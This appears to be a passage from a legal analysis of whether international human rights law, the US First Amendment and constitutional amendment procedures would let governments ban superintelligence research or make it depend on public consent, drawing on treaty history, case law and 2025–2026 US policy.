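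Article 4's drafters deliberately named only one permitted aim, the general welfare. According to Donders and Plozza, the drafters left out national security, public order, morals and the rights of others because they didn't think these aims justified limiting access to basic needs such as food or health care. If Article 4 is read in light of that history, a government can't justify banning research merely by showing that most citizens find it immoral. Donders and Plozza think that security, public order and health could count today, since they matter for research that might lead to biological or nuclear weapons. Even if only the general welfare counts, it may give a legislature more room to restrict research than German constitutional law does. A state could argue that a ban would prevent mass unemployment, without having to show that unemployment threatens a constitutional value.

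The Limburg Principles, which a group of international lawyers drew up in 1986 as a guide to the covenant, interpret the words "in a democratic society" in Article 4 as a further restriction on the state. Supporters of a popular veto might also cite these words as support, but the Limburg interpretation is more plausible, since Article 4 would otherwise hardly restrict elected governments at all.

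### What the drafters rejected

The clause on research grew out of one word in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which gives everyone the right "freely" to participate in cultural life. Kinzelbach traces the word to José Encinas, a Peruvian delegate. He proposed it three weeks before the UN adopted the declaration and less than a month after a military coup in Peru. He argued that nobody could create anything worthy of human beings without complete freedom, and the delegates approved his proposal by 38 votes to none, with two abstentions.

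The states agreed quickly because they had already argued about the purpose of science. The Soviet Union wanted the declaration to say that science should serve progress, democracy and peace. Several governments sympathised with these goals but feared that a state could use them to control scientists. Eleanor Roosevelt, the US delegate, rejected the "enslavement of science" for political ends, and Saudi Arabia's delegation observed that it could take generations to find out whether something had contributed to progress. The proposal lost by 25 votes to ten. Most states also rejected a similar Czechoslovak amendment while negotiating the covenant in the 1950s.

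The drafters refused to make science serve even democracy, which counts against reading the covenant as letting a majority decide what science is for. But they were voting on whether to give all science a political purpose. Nothing in those votes shows that they thought a state must tolerate a dangerous experiment, and their first debates took place soon after Hiroshima and during the Nuremberg trial of Nazi doctors. Donders and Plozza conclude that the drafters distinguished between the development of science, which states should not constrain, and its results, which should serve human interests. Advanced AI fits this distinction badly, because a model that could escape during testing would be both a research project and a dangerous application.

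The word "indispensable" caused a separate dispute. In 1953 Trygve Lie, the UN Secretary-General, warned that it might oblige states to respect only as much freedom as research strictly needs. The Philippines feared that governments would decide how much that was. The United Kingdom insisted on keeping the word so that states could limit research for reasons such as national security, public order and morality. Kinzelbach considers the word technically unnecessary, because Article 4 already permits limitations. It would also be odd for one adjective to permit limitations on grounds that the drafters had left out of Article 4.

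### Why the clause lay unused until 2020

The covenant took effect in 1976, but for decades governments and UN bodies paid almost no attention to its clause on research. Kinzelbach suggests that one reason was that human rights were divided between two treaties. Freedom of thought, expression and association went into a covenant on civil and political rights, which has its own committee. Freedom of research was put with the economic and social rights, partly because UNESCO regarded science as a form of culture.

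Besson (2023), in *Anticipation under the human right to science*, gives another reason. The 1948 declaration had treated science as something people take part in, but Article 15 reduced this to little more than a passive right to receive benefits, and states had no practice of applying it. They rarely discussed science in their reports to the committee that monitors the covenant, and the committee rarely raised it either. The committee did defend academic freedom in 1999, but as part of the right to education.

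### General Comment 25

In 2020 the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights finally explained what freedom of research covers. Its General Comment 25 tries to protect researchers and involve the public at the same time, as these paragraphs show:

| Paragraph | Content |
|---|---|
| 10 | Everyone has a right to take part in scientific progress and in decisions about its direction |
| 13 | Researchers may define their aims and methods, free from undue influence on their judgment |
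| 21 | Limitations must satisfy Article 4 and be proportionate, and the state must choose the least restrictive effective means |
| 22 | States may limit applications for safety, and the research process where it affects human beings; limits on the content of research carry "a strict burden of justification" |
| 40 | Research that affects indigenous peoples requires genuine consultation to obtain their free, prior and informed consent |
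| 52 | States must, as a priority, remove limits on research that are incompatible with Article 4 |
| 55 | Some decisions about the direction of research should be open to public scrutiny and citizen participation, "with due respect to scientific freedom" |
| 56 | Where an action may cause unacceptable harm, the precautionary principle calls for measures before science is certain |
| 57 | In controversial cases, society should be able to decide whether the risks are acceptable |

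Under paragraph 22, how hard a ban is to justify depends largely on what it limits. Forbidding a company to sell access to superintelligence would limit an application of research, while requiring it to keep an experimental model off the internet would limit the research process. A ban on investigating how to build superintelligence looks more like a limit on the content of research, which the state would find hardest to justify.

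The committee doesn't draw exact lines between these categories, but it gives an example in paragraph 68. Drug treaties restrict research on substances such as cannabis, and the committee thinks some of the treaties' classifications had too little scientific support. It says that prohibiting such research must satisfy Article 4 and that states should regularly revise their policies on these substances. By analogy, a state that banned research on superintelligence would need evidence of the danger and would have to reconsider the ban as the evidence changed.

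Paragraph 57 offers the most support for a popular veto, because it lets society judge the risks of "some scientific research" as well as of new technologies. But the committee also says there that states may limit research only in the circumstances set out in Article 4, so a public decision would still have to meet that article's conditions. The paragraph covers only risk, so it gives the public no power over research that is merely unpopular. The committee also calls for "informed, transparent and participatory public deliberation", which a citizens' assembly or a referendum after a serious campaign could provide, but an opinion poll could not.

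Paragraph 40 weakens the case for reading a general consent requirement into the comment. The committee expressly mentions consent for research that affects indigenous peoples, but mentions only scrutiny, participation and deliberation for the general public. It could have said so if it had wanted research to depend on the whole population's consent.

The committee also briefly discusses AI in paragraphs 72 to 76. It expects large gains in productivity but warns of unemployment and discrimination. It wants states to regulate emerging technologies internationally, because separate national rules would leave gaps, and to make large technology companies check how their activities affect human rights. It doesn't mention superintelligence or a ban on building any kind of AI.

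In *Right to participate in science*, her report as the UN's special rapporteur on cultural rights, Xanthaki (2024) adds that governments present science as the main solution to current problems even though scientific products, including AI, have helped cause them. Her 2025 report to the General Assembly also discussed AI, but mainly what it means for artists and creative work.

### The covenant as protection from majorities

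On one reading, the right to science works like a constitutional right and protects researchers from governments, including elected ones. Article 15(3) makes no exception for them, and the drafting history suggests that the drafters were especially worried about political control. The committee's strict burden for justifying limits on the content of research also fits this reading.

Besson wants the public to have a large role, but she describes protection against the majority as the primary justification of human rights. She criticises General Comment 25 on this ground for adopting a cost-benefit approach. If a state may override someone's right whenever the total gains exceed the losses, the right does little to protect a person whose interests conflict with those of many others.

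In *What could a human right to participate in science be?*, Wolff (2026) thinks the wording of Article 15 gives people the rights of consumers of science, not producers. They can enjoy its benefits, but the text doesn't mention a right to help choose what scientists investigate. Wolff acknowledges that UN bodies have since recognised a right to participate by treating science as part of culture, but he finds it debatable whether this is the natural reading of the 1948 declaration.

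Wolff is hard to rely on here because consumers also care about safety. If the covenant mainly protects people who use the results of science, it would be strange to ignore their interest in avoiding harmful results. Article 15 gives its rights to everyone, so it can't protect only professional scientists.

Wolff also argues that a right to participate in science should protect people with the ability and motivation to do science from being shut out because they are women, belong to a minority or learned their skills in an indigenous community instead of a university. Exclusion can deprive them of a way to flourish, contribute to other people's lives and amaze others with their discoveries. Many people and institutions have duties to prevent this. A parent shouldn't tell a daughter that science isn't for women, a laboratory must protect its staff from harassment, and the government must provide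 education.

On Wolff's account, the right to participate gives voters no power over a research programme. It also gives AI developers only limited help, because Wolff is concerned with people kept out of science by prejudice, and a ban on superintelligence would stop everyone from doing one kind of work.

Wolff sees a problem with letting everybody participate. Some "citizen science" is valuable, such as when amateurs help collect astronomical data, but someone who searches the internet for claims against vaccines may also call that research. Science therefore needs gatekeepers, although nobody has found a satisfactory rule for whom they should admit. This objection is weaker against public votes on risk. Experts may be better at estimating how likely an accident is, but that doesn't make them better at deciding how much danger other people should accept.

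### A public say as part of the right

The other reading treats public control of dangerous science as part of the right to science. Besson argues that this right includes protection against the adverse effects of science, so the state's duty to anticipate harm arises within it. If an experiment could have discriminatory effects, for example, the scientist and the people it might harm can both invoke the right to science, and the state has to settle the conflict between them. Lawyers usually treat safety as an outside limit. On that view, a state that stops a dangerous experiment restricts the right to science to protect a different right, such as the right to life.

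The duty to anticipate harm becomes more demanding as knowledge improves. The precautionary principle applies while serious and irreversible harm is possible but uncertain. Once science establishes that the harm will occur, precaution becomes a duty of prevention. The state doesn't have to guarantee safety at either stage. It breaches its duty only if it knew or should have known about the danger, could have acted, and failed to take reasonable care.

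A government could hardly claim it had not been warned about superintelligence, but it could dispute whether the danger is real and immediate, which human rights law usually requires before a state has to act. It could also show reasonable care by requiring safety tests instead of a ban. Donders and Plozza go further and suggest that states may sometimes be obliged to limit research that they know or ought to know endangers public health or other people's rights. They acknowledge the objection that precautions can hold back science and later prove unnecessary, and answer that any restriction must still satisfy Article 4.

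Besson wants the public to help anticipate harm through equal participation in "information, deliberation and decision". Her examples include British and Australian citizen juries on genome editing, and Switzerland's votes on research bans and moratoria, which she thinks other countries might copy. On this view, people can exercise the right to science by voting in a referendum on dangerous research. Xanthaki also recognizes a right to participate in anticipating harm (paragraph 59). She warns that technical impact assessments can't fully address questions of human dignity, and says that basing policy on science doesn't mean automatically adopting scientists' advice (paragraph 52).

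Besson also objects to letting scientists alone decide whether science is safe. She argues that judging the effects of science only by scientific certainty is circular, and that research meant to reduce the uncertainty can make the technology harder to stop. The Statement on Superintelligence would partly avoid this problem because it requires public buy-in as well as scientific consensus.

But participating in a decision is different from having the power to block it. Researchers are members of the public too, and equal participation doesn't imply that they must wait indefinitely for everyone else to agree. Besson also stresses the value of giving reasons when people disagree about what is reasonable, which counts against deciding by survey. Her argument is also limited because it mainly concerns harm to science as a public good, so people who fear that AI could kill them would do better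 to invoke the right to life.

Xanthaki also stops short of supporting a popular veto. She wants democratic control over science but distinguishes it from control by the state (paragraph 86), and she warns that amateurs must not drown out qualified scientists (paragraph 54).

Campaigners might find a more direct argument for consent in her discussion of the right not to participate (paragraphs 60 to 63). It rests partly on Article 7 of the covenant on civil and political rights, which forbids medical or scientific experiments on people without their free consent. They could argue that building superintelligence would be an experiment on all of humanity, so humanity would have to agree to it. But Article 7 requires each participant's consent, so every individual would have a veto and no majority could consent for the rest. It would also be hard to limit this reasoning to superintelligence,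 since cars and social media affected people who never agreed to them.

General Comment 25 gives the participatory reading better support, but that reading leads to public involvement in decisions about risk, and Article 4 still limits what those decisions may forbid. A parliament could hold a referendum on banning superintelligence and then defend the ban by pointing to the danger. It would find it much harder to defend a rule that kept safe research illegal because the public had voted against it.

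### Two Italian disputes over embryos

International bodies have had few opportunities to say whether a state may ban a field of research. Two cases came from Italy, whose Law 40 of 2004 forbids experiments on human embryos. Italian voters could have lifted much of this ban in a 2005 referendum, but only about a quarter of them voted, and the result was valid only if more than half did.

Adelina Parrillo had five frozen embryos from fertility treatment. Her partner died in November 2003, before a doctor could implant them. She later decided to donate them to research, but Italy's Law 40 prevented this. In *Parrillo v. Italy* (2015), she argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the ban violated her rights to private life and property, as well as freedom of expression, which she said included scientific research.

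The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention rather than the UN covenant, accepted that the case concerned the applicant's private life, because the embryos contained her genetic material. But it gave Italy wide discretion on a sensitive ethical question about which European countries disagreed. It noted that the Italian parliament had debated the law at length and that there was no evidence that her partner would have agreed to the donation. Sixteen of the 17 judges found no violation of her right to private life. The court declared her remaining complaints inadmissible, so it never decided whether the ban violated freedom of research.

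The judgment would encourage a European parliament that wanted to ban superintelligence after a thorough debate. Its value is limited, though, because Parrillo wanted to donate research material, and a scientist who faced prison for an experiment would have a stronger claim to freedom of research.

The second case reached the UN committee. UN News (2019) reports that a couple known as S.C. and G.P. asked an Italian clinic in 2008 to test their embryos for genetic disorders. The clinic refused, citing the ban on embryo research, and the couple had to go to court to get the tests. The clinic later transferred an embryo to the woman's uterus although she had changed her mind, because Italian law restricted her right to withdraw consent. She miscarried. The couple also wanted to donate embryos to research, but Italy's Constitutional Court held in 2016 that parliament had to decide how to balance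 embryos against science.

The couple then complained to the UN committee under Article 15 and other articles (*Views adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol of the Covenant*, 2019). The committee found that the forced transfer had violated the woman's rights to health and gender equality. It found no violation of the right to science, and did not decide whether Article 15 allows a state to ban embryo research. The decision therefore mainly concerns a patient's consent to treatment and gives very little guidance on the public's consent to research.

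### Who can enforce the right

The committee insists that states are legally obliged to follow its findings on individual complaints, according to Human Wrongs Watch's *Forced Pregnancy in Italy Violated 'Woman's Human Right to Health'* (2019). But the optional protocol that allows these complaints only requires a state to give the committee's views "due consideration" and reply within six months. The views don't bind national courts. Only about thirty states have joined the protocol, including Germany in 2023. China and the United Kingdom have ratified the covenant but not joined the protocol. Complaints must come from individuals or groups of individuals, so an AI company could not complain about its own treatment, though its researchers could complain about theirs.

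National courts can sometimes apply the covenant themselves. In Germany it ranks as a federal statute, so parliament can depart from it by passing a later statute. A German researcher would therefore do much better to rely on Article 5(3) of the Basic Law and cite the covenant in support.

Most of the remaining pressure is political. Romano, who represented S.C. and G.P., recommends in *Freedom of research and the right to science* using the Human Rights Council's regular reviews of each country, the reports that states submit under the covenant, and the work of UN special rapporteurs. These procedures can embarrass a government that bans research without good reason, but they can't overturn the ban.

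The right is weakest in the United States, where several leading AI companies are based. President Carter signed the covenant in 1977, but the Senate has never approved its ratification, so American researchers can't use Article 15 to challenge a federal ban.

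## Would the US First Amendment protect AI research from a ban?

An American laboratory fighting a federal ban would probably rely on the First Amendment, which forbids Congress from making laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The Supreme Court has never decided whether that freedom includes a right to do research. In *The Case Against Blanket First Amendment Protection of Scientific Research*, a note in volume 59 of the Stanford Law Review, Keane found that no court had directly addressed the question.

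The Supreme Court has come closest to this question in its cases on academic freedom. *Academic Freedom by Other Names* (Garfinkel, 2026) says the Court first formally recognised academic freedom as a First Amendment right in 1957. That year it overturned a contempt ruling against Paul Sweezy, a Marxist economist who had refused to answer New Hampshire's questions about a lecture. But Sweezy's case was about what a scholar may say to students, and an experiment isn't obviously speech.

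### How research might count as speech

Some argue that the First Amendment protects research because scientists can't publish the results of experiments they can't do. They compare research with newsgathering. But almost anything can be a step towards saying something. In 1965 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a man who wanted to visit Cuba to inform himself about it. The Court pointed out that keeping people out of the White House also stops them from gathering information, but that doesn't give them a First Amendment right to enter.

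Another argument relies on cases about computer code. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a munition, and Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, needed a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A district court and then a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with him because programmers use source code to communicate ideas. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the panel's opinion, so it is not binding precedent.

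Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. In his case, the Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. A year later, in *Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The law targeted what the program did, regardless of what it might also teach a reader.

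These cases help AI developers more with some parts of their work than with others. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, also argues that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, has also published the opposite view, that language models are "pure speech" because people make them from expression and use them to produce more. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

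A ban on superintelligence would apply before any weights existed, so the developer would have to show that the training run itself deserves protection. The code cases don't establish that, because they are about people who wanted to publish programs, and the developer wants to run one.

### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

Even if a court accepts that a law restricts speech, the law may survive. The outcome depends largely on how the court classifies it:

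| How the court sees the law | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| It limits conduct and doesn't raise a free-speech issue | A rational connection to a legitimate aim |
| It limits speech, but not because of its content | Intermediate scrutiny: the law substantially advances an important interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary |
| It limits speech because of its content | Strict scrutiny: the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
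| It stops a publication in advance, for example by court order | For national security, usually direct, immediate and irreparable damage |

A rule against loud concerts after 10 p.m. gets intermediate scrutiny, while a rule against loud jazz gets strict scrutiny.

Suppose Congress bans the largest training runs because many experts fear that a superintelligence would escape control, although nobody can prove that it would. Courts applying intermediate scrutiny give considerable weight to Congress's predictions. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the US market. The justices assumed without deciding that the law affected speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and didn't require the government to prove that China had already misused Americans' data.

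Under strict scrutiny, uncertain evidence usually counts against the government. California banned the sale of violent video games to minors, citing studies that linked the games to aggression. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 2011 because the studies showed correlation but didn't prove causation. A ban on AI training could easily fail for the same reason if it rested on divided expert opinion.

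Strict scrutiny doesn't always defeat a law, though. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group to teach peaceful dispute resolution to two organisations that the government had designated as terrorist. The government didn't have to show that either organisation was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think this precedent would help the government defend restrictions on AI, but more easily for models that could help terrorists make biological weapons than for models that might escape control, because some judges may find loss of control too abstract.

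### Laws against knowledge and laws against danger

In *Science as Speech*, Ram (2017) offers a way to choose between these tests when the government restricts an experiment. She argues that research deserves protection because it produces knowledge, and that a government that may not censor a finding shouldn't be able to suppress it by forbidding anyone to discover it. Her examples include research on gun violence, which might show that letting people carry guns openly saves lives or that it increases deaths. She rejects the arguments that research deserves protection because it precedes speech or because an experiment expresses a message, as burning a flag does.

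She therefore looks at the purpose of the law, adapting a test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card in protest. Under her version, the government must have the power to pass the law, the law must further an important interest unrelated to suppressing knowledge, and the restriction must go no further than necessary. Laws that protect human subjects or neighbours from an experiment are presumptively valid, while laws meant to keep people from learning something are presumptively invalid.

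Under this test, Congress could probably ban a training run because the model might escape the laboratory. It would have more trouble banning research into superintelligence on the ground that nobody should know how to build it. But the knowledge itself may be part of the danger, since a published algorithm could let a less careful company build the same system. Ram's distinction helps least in that case, because Congress would be suppressing the knowledge in order to prevent the danger.

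Ram concedes that courts can struggle to identify a law's purpose. A public-consent condition would make this harder, because some voters might fear an accident while others might dislike what the research could reveal about the human mind. Her definition of science, like the one the European Commission proposed in 2025, requires an attempt to add to general knowledge, so it could exclude companies that keep their findings secret.

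Keane argues for narrower protection and objects to the view that the First Amendment obviously protects cloning, stem cell and even bioweapons research. His note contrasts that view with a 1997 report by a federal bioethics commission, which said that freedom of inquiry isn't absolute and that society expects scientists to follow "widely held ethical principles". Ram doesn't want blanket protection either, so the two agree about many safety rules. A law based on moral disapproval is a harder case, and widely held principles might be enough to justify it. Under Ram's approach, a court would first ask whether the majority was trying to prevent harm or to prevent a discovery.

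Ram's approach seems better suited to a constitutional right because such a right, in the US as in Germany, would protect little if public disapproval alone could override it. But the approach is still a scholar's proposal, and a court could treat a training run as conduct rather than speech and require only a rational reason for banning it.

### Licensing models or classifying research

Mark and Scher compare two ways of controlling dangerous AI. Under a licensing system, a developer would have to demonstrate safety to get the government's approval to train or release a model. Under a classification system, officials could declare AI research secret and punish people who published it.

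Mark and Scher find classification much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. They expect the amendment to protect AI research in universities and probably in companies. An order not to publish is a "classic prior restraint", meaning that the government silences someone in advance instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed that publication would harm national security. Mark and Scher conclude that the government would need hard evidence of direct, immediate and irreparable damage, and that no precedent clearly allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones.

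Licensing is easier to defend than a ban because applicants can be approved. If a licensing requirement affects speech, the law must set clear standards, the authority must decide promptly, a court must be able to review the decision, and the government must justify a refusal. Some content-neutral systems need fewer safeguards. The authors warn that a moratorium on development would come closer to a classic prior restraint, if the First Amendment covers development at all. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supervised the project. On the page for a revised version, Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, the institute calls the analysis a starting point.

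The demand for clear standards resembles the German preference for entitlement licences. In 1969 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Fred Shuttlesworth, a civil rights leader who had marched in Birmingham, Alabama, without a permit. Officials could refuse permits on vague grounds such as decency and morals, which gave them too much power over who could speak.

Public approval would fail as a standard for the same reason, and also because a speaker's rights can't depend on how much the audience objects. In 1992 the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia county's parade fee because officials could charge more when they expected a hostile crowd. In 1943 the court ruled that schools couldn't force children to salute the flag, and said that fundamental rights "may not be submitted to vote; they depend on the outcome of no elections".

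This helps an AI developer only if the restricted activity is speech. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld a rule in Eastlake, Ohio, that required 55% of voters in a referendum to approve any change in permitted land use. The case concerned a property developer's plan to build a block of flats. A legislature defending a consent condition for AI would argue that a training run is like building the flats, while the AI company would argue that it is speech, like the parade.

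### Is a limit on computation a limit on expression?

The legislature's comparison is most plausible if the law limits computing power. A cap would apply to all very large training runs, whether the model was meant to write poems or predict protein structures, and wouldn't stop anyone from publishing an idea. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?* makes this argument using the example of driverless cars. A programmer may express something by writing the software, but the car's computer isn't expressing anything when it steers.

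The same article also includes the reply that a cap on the largest models would limit what people can express. Generative AI produces text, images and music, and artists already use it, as Refik Anadol did for an installation at New York's Museum of Modern Art. Because the models' main product is expression, supporters of the cap could hardly call this limit incidental.

The Supreme Court has ruled both ways on laws that affect the means of expression. In 1983 it struck down Minnesota's tax on paper and ink, which fell almost entirely on a few large newspapers. Three years later it let New York close a bookshop where prostitution was taking place, because the law targeted prostitution and applied to any building. A cap on computation is a bit like the ink tax, since it would affect only a few companies, most of which make systems that produce text. But if Congress adopted the cap because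 large models can do dangerous things, such as break into computers, it would be closer to the bookshop case. A cap that exempted models for weather forecasting but not chatbots would be harder to defend.

### Earlier American restrictions on research

The strictest American precedent is nuclear secrecy. Physicists began it themselves in 1940, when Leo Szilard and others held back papers that could have helped Germany build a bomb. The withheld work included evidence that graphite would work well in a reactor, a material German scientists had wrongly rejected in favor of scarce heavy water. After the war, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person works privately and has never seen a government document.

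Only one court has directly addressed this rule under the First Amendment, in 1979. The Progressive, a magazine, wanted to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together largely from public sources. A federal judge in Wisconsin forbade publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, so no higher court ruled on the judge's order.

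The case shows that a judge may accept a prior restraint when the feared disaster is big enough. It is a weak precedent for AI, because it doesn't bind other courts and everyone already knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had shown that AI could cause comparable destruction. The hacking incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 give the government better evidence of danger, but they fall far short of a nuclear explosion. The Atomic Energy Act also requires licences for reactors and nuclear material. Those licences are a better model for regulating training runs, because operating a reactor isn't speech, even if a physicist learns something from it.

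The closest American precedent for a popular veto over research comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms. Residents worried about escaping microbes, and the city council called for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and later extended it. The council also appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. The board questioned scientists for months and recommended allowing the research with safeguards somewhat stricter than the federal ones. The council wrote those safeguards into law in February 1977.

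Cambridge shows that members of the public can examine a technical risk closely and decide to accept it. The moratorium was short, and because the board had to give reasons, the scientists knew which precautions would satisfy the city. But no court ruled on the moratorium, so it doesn't show that a city may constitutionally stop research.

To limit research on dangerous viruses, the federal government has mostly used requests and its control of funding. In 2011 an advisory board asked the journals Nature and Science to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread more easily between ferrets. The board changed its mind after a moratorium and an international meeting, and the journals published the papers in full. In 2014 the government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, but, as Ram notes, it only asked privately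 funded researchers to stop. The pause ended in 2017, when officials began reviewing such projects individually.

An executive order of May 2025 again suspended federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives organisms new or stronger abilities, until officials had written a new policy. It also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, including proposals for new laws where the government lacked authority. As in Germany, withholding money raises fewer constitutional problems than a ban, but it has little effect on a company that pays for its own research. Conditions on a grant can still violate the First Amendment. In 1991 a court ruled that the government couldn't require Stanford University to get permission before publishing preliminary results of federally funded artificial heart research.

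### Right-to-compute laws

In April 2025 Montana enacted a Right to Compute Act, which treats the private use of computing resources for lawful purposes as part of the rights to property and free expression. State and local authorities may restrict that use only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This is essentially strict scrutiny, and a company in Montana can get this protection without persuading a court that computation is speech. The act also requires a risk-management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls.

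The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, adopted a version of the act, and lawmakers in New Hampshire and Ohio introduced their own proposals. A Montana city that wanted to follow Cambridge's example and suspend AI research would now have to meet the act's standard.

But the act is an ordinary statute, so Montana's legislature can repeal it or pass an exception to it. The act also couldn't block a national ban on superintelligence that complied with the federal Constitution, because federal law overrides state law. Keane makes the same point about the state constitutional right to stem cell research that California's voters approved in 2004.

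### The federal access scheme of 2026

The federal government already influences when companies release their most capable models, although Congress hasn't passed a licensing law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to these models up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

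Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable, which were available again from 1 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, how the administration reportedly approved a broad launch in July, and how it finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system".

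That description seems fair, since a company that has seen a competitor lose two products has good reason to treat a request as an order. Axios' *AI+ Government* similarly describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions without clear rules. Supporters of the scheme can answer that the order is formally voluntary and that Mythos's hacking abilities were a genuine security concern. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might also have restricted the model.

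If releasing a model is speech, the scheme is hard to reconcile with the safeguards for licences, because an applicant can't meet standards it hasn't seen and a court can't easily review a refusal that was never officially issued. The executive also needs legal authority to require licences, whether or not releasing a model is speech. Just Security, a law and policy website, argued in June that mandatory licensing would require an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt without one. OpenAI complied with the government's request, so there was no refusal for a judge to examine. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball asking who outside the laboratories would be entitled to sue.

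The scheme mainly concerns release, so a company could still train a model and study it internally. The public also has no say, because the executive decides. Voters and Congress can't judge the criteria because they haven't seen them.

### Recent rulings on AI laws

Courts have begun to treat some AI statutes as restrictions on speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down California's law against deceptive AI-generated election material on First Amendment grounds. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters ruled for a political committee that Montana had accused of breaking the state's law on election deepfakes (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). The law requires disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content, and the judge found it likely unconstitutional (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional,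 Judge Rules*, 2026). Her order protects only the committee and a former legislator (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, 2026).

Other judges have been more sceptical. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a Florida judge declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. In August 2026 a California judge refused to block a state law on addictive social media feeds. He reasoned that a personalised feed for minors is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not free speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The AI company xAI has sued to block Minnesota's ban on tools that undress people in photographs (Masnick and Gellis, Techdirt).

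TechFreedom, a group that campaigns against technology regulation, argues for broad protection in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026). The deepfake rulings support that argument only in part. They concern political advertising, which is speech whether a person or a model makes it, and have little bearing on whether a company may train the model. None of these cases involves a limit on AI research.

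## What can voters do by referendum or constitutional amendment?

An ordinary majority can't override a constitutional right, but the majority required to amend the constitution can usually change it. If a court struck down a public-consent condition for superintelligence, supporters could try to write the condition into the constitution. In Germany they would have to persuade politicians, while in Switzerland and many US states they could propose the amendment directly to voters.

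### Who can change the constitution

| Place | Passing a statute | Amending the constitution | Can citizens propose an amendment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Majority in the Bundestag; some laws also need the Bundesrat's consent | Two thirds of the Bundestag's members and of the Bundesrat's votes | No |
| Switzerland | Majority in both chambers; 50,000 citizens can demand a popular vote | Majority of voters and of cantons | Yes, with 100,000 signatures |
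| California | Legislature and governor, or a majority of voters | Majority of voters | Yes, with signatures equal to 8% of the last vote for governor |
| United States | Majority in both houses and the president's signature | Two thirds of both houses and three quarters of the states | No |

Article 79 of the Parliamentary Council's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949) requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers for an amendment. That is currently 420 of the 630 members of the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and 46 of the 69 votes in the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit. In 2000 most members of the Bundestag voted to add animal protection to the Basic Law, but the Christian Democrats were opposed and the proposal fell short of two thirds. It passed in 2002, after the Christian Democrats had changed their minds.

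German citizens can't propose or vote on amendments to the Basic Law. Under Article 20, the people exercise their authority through "elections and other votes", but at the federal level the Basic Law provides for other votes mainly when states redraw their boundaries. Article 146 also allows the German people to adopt a new constitution. A binding national referendum on superintelligence would therefore probably require a constitutional amendment, and a referendum in a single state couldn't override federal law.

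Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' part in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. It doesn't list the articles in between, including Article 5, which guarantees freedom of research. Two thirds of both chambers could therefore add a limitation clause to that freedom, or make the development of superintelligence conditional on public consent.

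In 2004, however, the Federal Constitutional Court reviewed an amendment that allowed police to hide microphones in homes, and held that Article 79(3) also protects the part of any other basic right that follows from human dignity. An amendment that forced scientists to profess an official doctrine might fail for this reason. Human dignity seems much less likely to require the state to let a company train a particular kind of model.

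In Switzerland, 100,000 citizens can propose a constitutional amendment by signing a popular initiative within 18 months. It passes if most voters and most cantons, the Swiss member states, accept it. Parliament can invalidate an initiative that mixes unrelated subjects or violates the most basic rules of international law, such as the ban on torture. Freedom of research isn't one of those rules, so Swiss voters could restrict it through such an amendment.

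The double majority can also make a ban hard to remove. In 2020, 50.7% of Swiss voters supported an initiative to make companies liable for damage abroad, but it failed because most cantons rejected it. If Switzerland wrote a ban on superintelligence into its constitution and public opinion later changed, a majority of that size wouldn't be enough to lift the ban. The drafters could avoid this by including an easier way to repeal it, such as a simple majority of voters.

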